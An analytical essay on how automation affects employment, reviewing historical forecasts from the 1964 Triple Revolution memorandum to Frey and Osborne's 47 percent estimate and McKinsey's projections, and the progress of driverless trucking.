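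Technology very likely contributed to the retail losses. Online shopping grew from 7 percent of retail sales in 2015 to 15.6 percent, and retail output per worker rose much faster than in the rest of the economy. But online shops need people to pack and deliver goods. The number of stockers and order fillers rose by about a million between 2013 and 2023, more than the number of retail sales jobs lost, and the number of light delivery drivers rose by 29 percent.

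The evidence that machines halted the growth of low-paid service work is weaker. Deming and colleagues attribute the halt mainly to rising wages and a shortage of workers. Higher wages could still lead to automation later.

### Do automated jobs shrink?

A base rate treats all occupations of a given size alike. A measure of automation would improve on it if it could identify the ones about to shrink. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for a link between automation and changes in pay or employment, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 US jobs were between 1999 and 2019. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose either.

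They also tested what predicts how automated a job is. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in automation between jobs. Twenty-five ordinary job features explained about 55 percent, and adding the two scores explained little more. The best single predictor was whether equipment speed sets the pace of work. The features that predicted automation did not change over the twenty years, which is evidence against the idea that a new kind of automation had begun by 2019.

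The finding on employment is less conclusive than it sounds. The data had 1,505 reports for 832 jobs, fewer than two per job, so most jobs offered at most one change to study. Errors in the ratings would also hide a real effect. In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson acknowledges that changes in what people mean by "automated" may mask a rise in the overall level of automation, and that narrow groups of jobs, such as those using robots, may show effects that the average does not. Hanson added in 2025 that five more years of data had made little difference.

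One would also expect an average of zero if automation expanded some occupations and shrank others. Bessen found evidence of both in US data since 1980. Employment grew about 1.7 percent a year faster in an occupation with average computer use than in one without computers. But an occupation grew more slowly where other workers in the same industry used computers, because some work moved to those workers. The net effect was a gain of about 0.45 percent a year, with well-paid jobs growing and low-paid ones declining.

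Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, did find that exposure to new technology predicts job losses, using patents and census data from 1850 onwards. They had a language model list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade, about 14 per occupation. They then converted the task descriptions and summaries of patents into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared them. A task counted as exposed to a patent if their similarity was in the top 5 percent. The main equation relates this exposure to employment:

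log(N_o,T+10 / N_o,T) = β M_o,T + γ K_o,T + controls

N_o,T is employment in occupation o in year T, and M is the average exposure of the occupation's tasks over the next decade. K measures how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. If new machines affect only some tasks, workers can spend more time on the others, so γ should be positive even if β is negative.

Occupations with exposure one standard deviation above the average (higher than in roughly five in six occupations) grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. An occupation that would otherwise have grown by 9 percent would instead have shrunk by about 3 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration offset 6 to 7 points of the loss. The effect of a decade's inventions kept building for about fifty years, which suggests that many employers adopt new machines long after inventors patent them.

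Job losses consistently followed the exposure of manual tasks. Exposure of mental tasks went with job gains before the 1960s and losses afterwards. Employment also fell among people already working in the exposed occupations, so the losses did not come only from young people choosing other work.

New technology might not have caused these losses, since inventors may have focused on occupations whose prospects were already changing. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues used only the part of exposure that they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other technical fields. The results were similar, which supports the view that new technology caused the losses.

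The estimates are of limited use for predicting what will happen to a particular trade. Employment growth per decade varied between occupations with a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points, and the two exposure measures and the controls explained only 2 to 5 percent of that variation. The results also compare occupations with one another, so they cannot show whether technology reduced total employment. They are weak for 1880 to 1920, when the census often changed its definitions. Matching patents to occupations by wording also produces some errors. The method correctly linked automatic telephone exchanges to telephone operators, but it wrongly linked a patent for a cotton picker's spindle to textile weavers.

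### The wait before a machine arrives

Job losses from a new machine cannot begin until employers start using it. Adoption lags average 45 years in Comin and Hobijn and 41 years in Fink and colleagues, but they vary greatly between technologies. The table shows some of the newer estimates, averaged over the countries with usable data.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
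|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Trucks | 1885 | 38 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 35 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

In rich countries, lags have shortened more slowly than the worldwide averages suggest. Fink and colleagues' estimated trend for advanced economies implies a lag of about 23 years for a technology invented in 1900 and about 12 years for one invented in 2000. Individual technologies vary widely around this trend. American farmers had about 1,000 tractors by 1910, 18 years after the invention date in the table, while the average lag across countries was 65 years.

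The very short recent lags are also partly due to the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a prototype that General Motors built in 1973, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which leaves out its years of development. The only post-1990 technologies in their data are three generations of mobile network, and phone companies could install the later ones on masts they already owned.

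Recent technologies that required new equipment on a large scale took longer. The average lag was 23 years for wind power and 56 for solar power, counting from a large wind turbine in 1978 and the first silicon solar cell in 1954. A machine that cleans floors or picks fruit is more like these than like a new mobile network, because someone has to build, sell and maintain each one. If such a machine exists only as a prototype, the starting probability of a fast decline in the next ten years should rise very little.

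## Forecasts of mass job loss from 1964 to the 47 percent estimate

People who forecast mass job loss have usually started from what new machines seem able to do and given little attention to how fast occupations had shrunk before. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of more than thirty American writers, academics, union officials and activists, took this approach in a memorandum it sent to President Lyndon Johnson that March. The signers, who included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, warned that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes.

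### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The three revolutions of the title were in weapons, human rights and production. The committee called the last of these "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It expected cybernation to bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour.

The committee pointed out that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. Official unemployment had stayed at 5.5 percent or more since 1960, and the committee thought about 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. Many experts expected cybernation to be especially effective in services. If they were right, the committee wrote, there would be "no significant job creation" in the private sector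 in coming years. It called on the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

The memorandum gave no date, and its signers thought no responsible observer would try to state the exact pace. But they insisted that the problem was already pressing, not three or four generations away.

They wrote that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". A breakdown in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, for a period ending a year later, suggests where that figure came from. Government hiring accounted for 46 percent of the new jobs, government purchasing for 19 percent, nonprofit institutions for 16 percent and part-time jobs from private demand for 14 percent. That leaves 5 percent, or about 215,000, for full-time jobs from private demand. The 200,000 figure therefore leaves out part-time workers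 and anyone a private company hired to fill a government order.

The forecast failed quickly. Private payrolls grew from about 49 million people in 1964 to about 58 million in 1969. Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s, and public concern about automation faded. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, and the committee had argued that military spending was already propping up employment. But private employment kept growing long after the war ended.

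### What the automation commission concluded

Congress was considering an inquiry into automation before the memorandum arrived. Senator Philip Hart introduced a bill for a national commission on March 10, twelve days before the date on the committee's letter, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. The commission that followed included union leader Walter Reuther, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., and economist Robert Solow.

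In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress found that technological change had sped up, but that a sharp break had not occurred and was unlikely in the next decade. It rejected both the view that machines were about to make paid work obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent.

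The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. By its reasoning, unemployment falls only when

growth in output > growth in output per hour + growth in the workforce − yearly fall in hours per worker

Output per hour in the whole economy, including government, was growing by about 2.8 percent a year. The commission expected the workforce to grow by 1.9 percent a year, and hours per worker were falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by roughly 4.3 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent. The commission argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". By this it meant that machines largely determined which workers lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

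Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for the commission and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield found that 12 innovations in four industries took about 14 years to get from invention to first use, and then between one and 15 years to reach half the firms in the industry. The commission concluded that any discovery likely to have a large economic effect by the mid-1970s was probably already in commercial development. This gave forecasters a more useful guide than the memorandum had, because they could look at products nearing the market.

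The commission recognized that displacement caused hardship. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, pointed out in the introduction that coal mining had lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, or 8.4 percent a year. The commission recommended that government act as employer of last resort and guarantee a minimum income for families who could not support themselves. Its outlook was still less alarming than the memorandum's, because it expected jobs to remain plentiful if demand kept growing. Five of its members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

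At the commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 88.7 million Americans would have jobs in 1975, up from 70.4 million in 1964. The actual figure was about 86 million. The projection assumed 3 percent unemployment, but 1975 was a recession year with a rate of 8.5 percent. The later count also left out 14- and 15-year-olds, which explains part of the gap. The commission's forecast was still far closer than the committee's.

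### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

The most influential modern estimate came from the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment. They argued that computers were no longer limited to routine work because they could now learn patterns from data.

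Frey and Osborne matched job descriptions from the O\*NET database to official employment figures for 2010, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of US jobs.

They then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing those they felt most confident about. They read each job description and gave the occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1, including cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers and accountants. Plumbers, waiters, hairdressers and maids were among those that got a 0.

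To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measurable features. They identified three kinds of work, which they called bottlenecks, that they expected to remain hard for machines, and chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent them.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
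| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

They fed the labels and ratings into a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that gives similar scores to occupations with similar features. The classifier first assigns each occupation a score f, which can be any number, and then turns it into a probability:

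P = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. The method lets the effect of one feature depend on the others, which a simple linear model does not. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled examples gets a probability close to 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. This shows good agreement with the researchers' own opinions, but the test used no data on jobs that machines had actually taken over.

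Finally, they classed every job as high risk if its occupation had a probability of automation of 0.7 or more. These occupations accounted for 47 percent of US jobs. Occupations between 0.3 and 0.7 accounted for 19 percent, and those below 0.3 for 33 percent.

The cut-off matters a great deal for some large occupations. The researchers had labelled maids and housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.69. An increase of 0.01 would have put every worker in that occupation in the high-risk group.

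### A claim about capability that people read as a forecast

The 47 percent figure is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might be able to do. Frey and Osborne called these jobs potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would replace, which would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They modelled none of these factors, and they also left out new jobs and changes in the mix of tasks within an occupation.

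Many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear by the early 2030s, and the paper partly supports that reading. Frey and Osborne suggested treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace workers in high-risk occupations relatively soon. They also wrote that truck driving would soon be automated. The paper's section on limitations is much more cautious than its introduction.

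In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the Oxford study by August 2019. Other researchers had applied its probabilities to Germany, Japan, South Africa and many other countries. Because the probabilities were based on American job descriptions, they are a doubtful guide to countries where the same job title may cover different work for much lower pay.

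Responding to the common reading of their estimate, Frey and Osborne said in 2018 that they had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to new technology and had not predicted the pace of automation or mass unemployment. This describes their calculation fairly but does not explain the "rough timeline" in their paper.

### Nine percent or 47?

The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may enter figures all day, while another spends half the day advising clients. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, and then calculated a probability for each worker. By this method, only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

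Coelli and Borland criticize the 47 percent figure, but they also doubt that the gap between 9 and 47 percent arises because whole jobs are much harder to automate than occupational averages suggest. The survey data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which blurred the differences between occupations. Suppose a group contains two equally large occupations with automation probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. If the occupations are treated separately, half of the group's workers are above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk. If the data combine them, every worker gets a probability close to the average of 0.65, and none counts as high risk.

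Frey and Osborne made a different objection in their 2018 reply. The 9 percent estimate also used workers' personal characteristics, such as education, so a highly educated driver could appear safer from automation than a less educated one doing the same work, even though a machine that can drive the vehicle would replace either of them.

Both estimates depend on the same 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues based their lower figure on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. If the labels are wrong, both estimates are unreliable.

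### Problems with the labels

Coelli and Borland found several of the 47 percent study's labels hard to defend. Its researchers labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the occupation's official task list includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. They also labelled jobs on the assumption that enough data would be available, but collecting that data is a large part of the work in many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine mental occupations they labelled automatable, 12 had an average or above-average need to gather information.

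The estimate's most serious problem for manual work concerns dexterity. Frey and Osborne argued that robots would continue to have difficulty handling irregular objects, a problem engineers were unlikely to solve fully within a decade or two. But Coelli and Borland found no relationship between the 70 labels and the ratings for dexterity and cramped spaces. Across all 702 occupations, those that needed more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation. In Frey and Osborne's own results, manual dexterity averaged 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones.

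This probably happened because manual jobs tend to need little originality or persuasion, and the classifier associated low ratings on those features with high risk. The method mostly separated jobs by their creative and social demands, so it rated many low-paid manual jobs as high-risk even though, by Frey and Osborne's own argument, their physical demands should have protected them for some time.

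Coelli and Borland also recalculated the share of jobs at high risk using different cut-offs. The second column of figures comes from their simpler model, a standard logistic regression fitted to the same labels and features.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent | 58 percent |
| 0.7 | 48 percent | 54 percent |
| 0.9 | 31 percent | 38 percent |
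| 0.95 | 17 percent | 31 percent |

The 0.7 row differs slightly from 47 percent because Coelli and Borland counted only employees. Nothing in the method justifies choosing 0.7 over other cut-offs, so "between a sixth and two-thirds of jobs" would have described the result as well as 47 percent did.

### What happened to the high-risk jobs

If all the high-risk jobs disappeared at an even pace over 20 years, a quarter would be gone after five. Coelli and Borland found that employment in these occupations grew by about 7.4 percent from 2013 to 2018, compared with 10.9 percent in the other occupations. The difference was small enough that chance could explain it.

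The probabilities predicted job growth somewhat better when Coelli and Borland used the full range instead of the cut-off. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the probabilities explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, and they did not clearly improve the prediction once the comparison took account of the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. That distinction had already singled out routine office and sales jobs, which grew by about 1 percent, while each of the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 percent.

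Frey and Osborne were most wrong about personal care aides, whom they rated at high risk of automation. The number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

These results are evidence against reading 47 percent as a forecast of job loss. They are weaker evidence on whether machines could have done the work. Five years is also a short time for new machinery to spread.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extended the test to 2019 through 2024 and reported average changes in employment for 70 occupations. The medians below for each group of occupations are calculated from those figures.

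| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3 percent | −3.5 percent |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6 percent | −7.5 percent |
| Low (under 0.3) | 16 | +8 percent | +0.5 percent |

The low-risk group did best, which looks better for Frey and Osborne, but the averages give an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with a million. The number of fashion and other models, a tiny occupation with an automation probability of 0.98, grew by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk average drops to about −6 percent, the same as for the moderate group. Much of the low-risk average comes from a few occupations such as prosthodontists, whose numbers grew by 55 percent.

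The 70 occupations come from lists of the 40 where Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was most applicable and the 40 where it was least applicable, so they are not a representative sample either. Cashiers and janitors are on neither list. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes.

Results varied widely within the high-risk group. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51 percent, or 13 percent a year, and employment of switchboard operators fell by 47 percent. Employment of roofers' helpers fell by 42 percent, but employment of roofers rose by 5 percent. Employment of industrial truck and tractor operators, who include forklift drivers, rose by 28 percent despite an estimated 0.93 probability of automation. The jobs that Frey and Osborne had marked as vulnerable therefore included some of the fastest declines of recent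 years, but also a good deal of growth.

### Official projections missed in both directions

Official projections are an alternative to forecasts based on technical capability. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for each occupation, combining past trends with its economists' research on new technology and allowing for growth in population and demand. Frey and Osborne argued that these projections lag behind technology because they assume normal progress without breakthroughs.

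The table compares the projections for 2008 to 2018 with what happened.

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −3 percent | −41 percent |
| Telemarketers | −11 percent | −51 percent |
| Cashiers | +4 percent | +3 percent |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | −1 percent | +28 percent |
| All occupations | +10 percent | +7 percent |

The bureau correctly predicted the direction of change in employment for programmers and telemarketers but badly underestimated its speed. It expected telemarketing jobs to decline by about 1 percent a year, and they declined by almost 7 percent. It also expected a slight decline in jobs moving freight by hand, but warehouse work boomed, so a forecast that robots would soon replace warehouse workers would have been even less accurate.

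Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 0.99 probability of automation, so their warning about that occupation was more useful than the official figure. They gave computer programmers only 0.48. Employment in both occupations collapsed, but this is not good evidence for their argument about machine learning. Both were already shrinking fast before the recent advances in AI, so older software and the movement of work abroad more likely explain much of the decline.

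Projections that stay close to past trends are usually fairly accurate for large occupations that change slowly, such as cashiers. But they miss most sudden collapses, which happen regularly among small occupations. A projection of slow decline therefore offers little reassurance to people in a small occupation whose work is already disappearing.

### McKinsey's 400 to 800 million

In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that automation could displace 400 million to 800 million workers worldwide by 2030. The lower number came from its middle scenario for the speed of adoption, in which machines took over about 15 percent of working time, and the higher number from its fastest scenario, in which they took over about 30 percent. Headlines usually left out the slowest scenario, in which about 10 million workers would be displaced.

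In McKinsey's middle scenario, automation removes an average of about 1.2 percent of existing jobs a year from 2016 to 2030. In its fastest scenario, the average is about 2.5 percent. These rates are about two and four times the 20th-century rate in the United States, where shrinking occupations lost an average of 0.6 percent of all jobs a year. The comparison is loose because McKinsey's numbers also include displacement in occupations that keep growing.

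No statistical agency counts the workers automation has displaced worldwide, so the exact number is unknown with four years of the forecast period left. World employment has kept growing except for a drop in 2020. This does not refute McKinsey's estimate of job losses, because McKinsey also expected rising incomes, ageing populations and investment to create 555 million to 890 million jobs over the same period, more than enough to offset the losses in most of its scenarios.

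The American record is a better check, and in the calm years up to 2019 it looked much more like the slow scenario than the fast one. For displacement to reach even 400 million worldwide by 2030, much of it will probably have to come in the last few years of the period. McKinsey has meanwhile become more confident about the technology. In 2023, citing generative AI, it put its middle estimate of when machines would take over half of today's work activities at around 2045, about a decade earlier than before.

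## Truck drivers

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 0.79 probability of automation, and within a few years truck driving had become the standard example of a job expected to disappear soon. In October 2016, a truck with self-driving equipment from Otto, a startup that Uber had just bought, carried 50,000 cans of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado interstate while its driver sat in the back of the cab. Three of the most quoted forecasts about truck-driving jobs were published within the next eight months.

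### What forecasters expected in 2016 and 2017

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published by White House economists in December 2016, estimated that automated vehicles could leave 2.2 million to 3.1 million US jobs "threatened or substantially altered". To get this range, the economists judged what share of jobs was at risk in each of six groups of drivers. They chose 80 to 100 percent for the 1.68 million heavy-truck drivers of 2015, or 1.34 million to 1.68 million jobs, and 20 to 60 percent for drivers of light delivery trucks. The estimate gave no date for these changes, and it included jobs that could change substantially without anyone losing them.

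In May 2017, Goldman Sachs economists forecast that US drivers could lose about 25,000 jobs a month, or 300,000 a year, at the peak of the shift to automated vehicles, with most of the losses in trucking. Adoption has not yet reached the stage this forecast describes.

In *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, calculated that automated trucks could cut demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030. At the upper end, 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million jobs would no longer be needed. The forum presented this as a scenario for fast adoption. It added that more than 2 million working drivers could lose their jobs even if the prospect of automation kept newcomers out of the trade.

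None of the three predictions has strictly reached its deadline. The forum's deadline is the nearest, four years away, and so far employment has risen. The United States had about 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers in 2008, 2.03 million in 2019 and 2.24 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number grew by 1.1 percent a year up to 2019 and by about 2 percent a year after that. To halve by the end of 2030, it would have to fall by about 16 percent a year from now, more than twice as fast as the number of elevator operators fell in the 1960s.

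The bureau projects that employment will rise 4 percent from 2024 to 2034, with about 238,000 openings a year. Nearly all of these openings will replace drivers who retire or change occupation, so roughly a tenth of the workforce leaves each year. Median pay was $57,440 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all US workers. Truck driving is manual but not low-wage work, so its pay does little to discourage automation.

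### How many of them drive long distances

Headline estimates of how many truckers automation threatens often start from 3 million. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that figure comes from a broad category that also includes delivery drivers and people who sell goods from a van. The narrower category of heavy-truck and tractor-trailer drivers had 1.7 million jobs when those estimates appeared, and even it includes people such as cement-truck drivers, who rarely make the long highway runs best suited to automation.

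Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the truck, couple trailers, secure the load and check it on the way, refuel, stop at weigh stations, handle paperwork and deal with customers. Many also load and unload freight. A local driver who makes ten stops a day may spend more time on these tasks than driving, while a long-haul driver may spend a whole shift on one interstate.

In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that trucks that drive themselves on highways put roughly 300,000 to 400,000 jobs at risk. To reach this figure, they excluded delivery and sales drivers, then used federal data on how far trucks travel to separate long-haul work from the rest.

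The sociologist Steve Viscelli reached a similar number by a different method in *Driverless? Autonomous Trucks and the Future of the American Trucker* (2018). Viscelli went through the industry segment by segment and counted 294,000 jobs in which drivers covered long distances with few specialised duties. These drivers hauled standard trailers full of one customer's goods or made overnight runs between the depots of parcel and part-load carriers. Most tanker and flatbed jobs did not qualify, because their drivers handle dangerous liquids or tie down awkward loads. About 83,000 of the jobs counted were with the parcel and part-load carriers, which offer some of the best pay in the trade.

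Viscelli also expected automation to create local driving jobs. If a truck can drive itself only between depots beside the highway, people have to bring trailers to one depot and collect them from the other. If a 600-mile delivery takes eleven hours, including half an hour on city streets at each end, automating the highway part removes ten hours of driving and leaves two short trips for local drivers. If long-distance freight gets cheaper and shippers send more of it, the number of short trips grows. Viscelli worried that these local jobs would pay badly.

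Weather greatly affects how much long-haul trucking could be automated. In *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* (2022), Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav used a federal survey of freight shipments to estimate that automated trucks driving between depots could affect up to 94 percent of long-haul drivers' hours if the trucks could run everywhere in all weather, but only about 10 percent if they stayed in the southern states where companies were testing them.

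The estimates of 300,000 to 400,000 jobs are therefore reasonable for the number exposed to the present technology if it were fully deployed. Later trucks that could also handle city streets and loading docks would threaten many of the other 1.8 million or so drivers.

### Trucks with nobody aboard

"Driverless" here means that a truck has no human in it, although remote staff may help when it gets stuck. Companies often use the word more loosely, for a truck that drives itself while an observer sits in the cab. The difference matters for jobs because the carrier still has to pay the observer.

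By this stricter standard, the largest American fleet with published numbers works in an oilfield. Kodiak, a Californian company, has run trucks with empty cabs for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin of west Texas since December 2024. Atlas owned 35 trucks with Kodiak's system by the end of June 2026, and they had logged more than 40,000 hours of paid work, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The photograph in Knutsson (2026), *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*, shows one of the trucks on a private road. Like an assembly line, a private road with little other traffic makes the task easier for a machine.

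Kodiak's highway trucks still carried an observer in late September. The company has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston since 2019 and plans to remove the observer on that route by the end of 2026. It measures its readiness by the completeness of its safety case, which is the evidence that the truck can operate safely on a given route. Kodiak considered 84 percent of the case materially complete in February and 93 percent at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). At that pace of 1.5 points a month, it would finish in January 2027, slightly behind its target. The last few points could easily take more or less time, and Kodiak itself decides what counts as complete.

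Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, has gone further on public highways. It began commercial service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer back in the cab because the trucks contained prototype parts, Trucking Dive reported. Aurora has since added routes from Fort Worth to El Paso (600 miles) and Phoenix (1,000 miles), and between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border. It also hauls sand between Midland and Monahans, in west Texas, with nobody behind the wheel, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*.

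In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, made by International, that can run without the observer. Around the end of that month it had 25 trucks operating, and only a handful were the new model, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. Most trucks in the fleet that Aurora called driverless in mid-2026 therefore had a person inside.

Other companies are at earlier or less clearly documented stages. Waabi, a Canadian startup, describes its system as ready for commercial use. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn.

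Carriers want driverless trucks partly because they can run long routes without rest breaks. US rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel and then require 10 hours off. At an average of about 60 miles an hour, a lone driver needs almost 27 hours, including the break, to get from Fort Worth to Phoenix, while a driverless truck needs about 17. The carrier saves the driver's wages and gets more trips out of an expensive truck.

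Until recently, bad weather offset much of that advantage. It limited Aurora's operations in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, and a software release in early 2026 extended them to rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora has also been testing ways to handle the driver's other duties, including supervised weigh station stops and fuelling by truck stop staff. Like elevator operators, drivers may keep their jobs until machines can do every essential task.

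### Targets and deliveries

Aurora first planned to launch commercially in 2024 and then moved the date to April 2025, according to Supercar Blondie's *Aurora CEO confirms hundreds of driverless trucks will be on American roads in 2026*. It roughly met the second date, but with a smaller fleet than planned. In late 2024, it intended to start with up to 10 trucks and have tens by the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. In late October 2025, it had five and had cut its year-end target to 10, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*.

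In its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, Aurora set a goal of operating more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. It had 25 at the end of July, so it needed to expand its fleet more than eightfold in five months. Aurora had promised the new trucks for the second quarter, but they arrived about three weeks late.

Aurora's revenue is a rough guide to how quickly its fleet grew in the autumn. The company took in $2 million in the second quarter, and *Analysts' Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)* (Wilder, 2026) reports $3 million for the third. In July, Aurora still expected $14 million to $16 million for the year. Even if the first quarter had matched the second, Aurora would need at least $7 million in the fourth to reach the bottom of that range. It could still have had a fleet of 200 by New Year's Eve, because trucks that start work in December earn little before January,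 but the revenue suggests that few of them were hauling freight by the end of September.

Aurora has better evidence of demand than its predecessors had. The carrier Hirschbach agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. In October, Charger Logistics signed a memorandum for up to 500 more in 2027 and 2028, a weaker commitment than a firm order, according to Auto24's *Ера далекобійників минає*. Aurora says it is aiming for 30,000 trucks in 2030. Roush, the firm that fits Aurora's equipment to the new model, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

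Investors have heard such plans before. In 2018, Uber closed the truck project that grew out of Otto, less than two years after the beer delivery. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that many startups in the sector had failed by the early 2020s and that it is only now showing the first real signs of progress. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that money went to development rather than running trucks, so the loss is a poor guide to what a truck will cost a carrier once thousands are on the road. Until then, the company depends on investors to keep funding it.

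### Rules and the supply of drivers

Driverless trucks have lagged behind robotaxis, which already carry passengers in ten US metropolitan areas, even though highways look simpler than city streets. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, gives two reasons. A robotaxi company can begin in one city that allows it, but a long-haul truck crosses state lines and needs permission in each state. A truck's mistakes are also more dangerous. At 65 miles an hour, a fully loaded truck needs more than 500 feet to stop, compared with about 300 for a car, so its sensors have to recognise hazards from much farther away.

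The legal obstacle shrank considerably in 2026. In April, California lifted its ban on testing heavy autonomous trucks on public roads. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The permits cover only testing, and commercial service requires a further step. California matters because the route from the warehouses east of Los Angeles to Texas is one of the country's main trucking corridors, and an automated truck is much less useful on that route if it has to stop at the Arizona border.

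A smaller federal rule was an obstacle for every truck without a driver. It requires a driver who stops on the shoulder of a highway to get out and place warning triangles behind the truck. The Department of Transportation recently allowed autonomous trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Many trucks still carried observers for other reasons, so one technology firm exaggerated when it described the triangles as the one thing preventing true driverless operation.

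Congress is considering a national framework for autonomous trucks. A bill by the California congressman Vince Fong to override state laws on them became part of the Build America 250 Act, a large transport bill that was still before Congress at the end of September. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation was also revising its rules in October. If the bill passes, companies will no longer have to persuade states one by one, and states that oppose the technology will lose much of their power to slow it.

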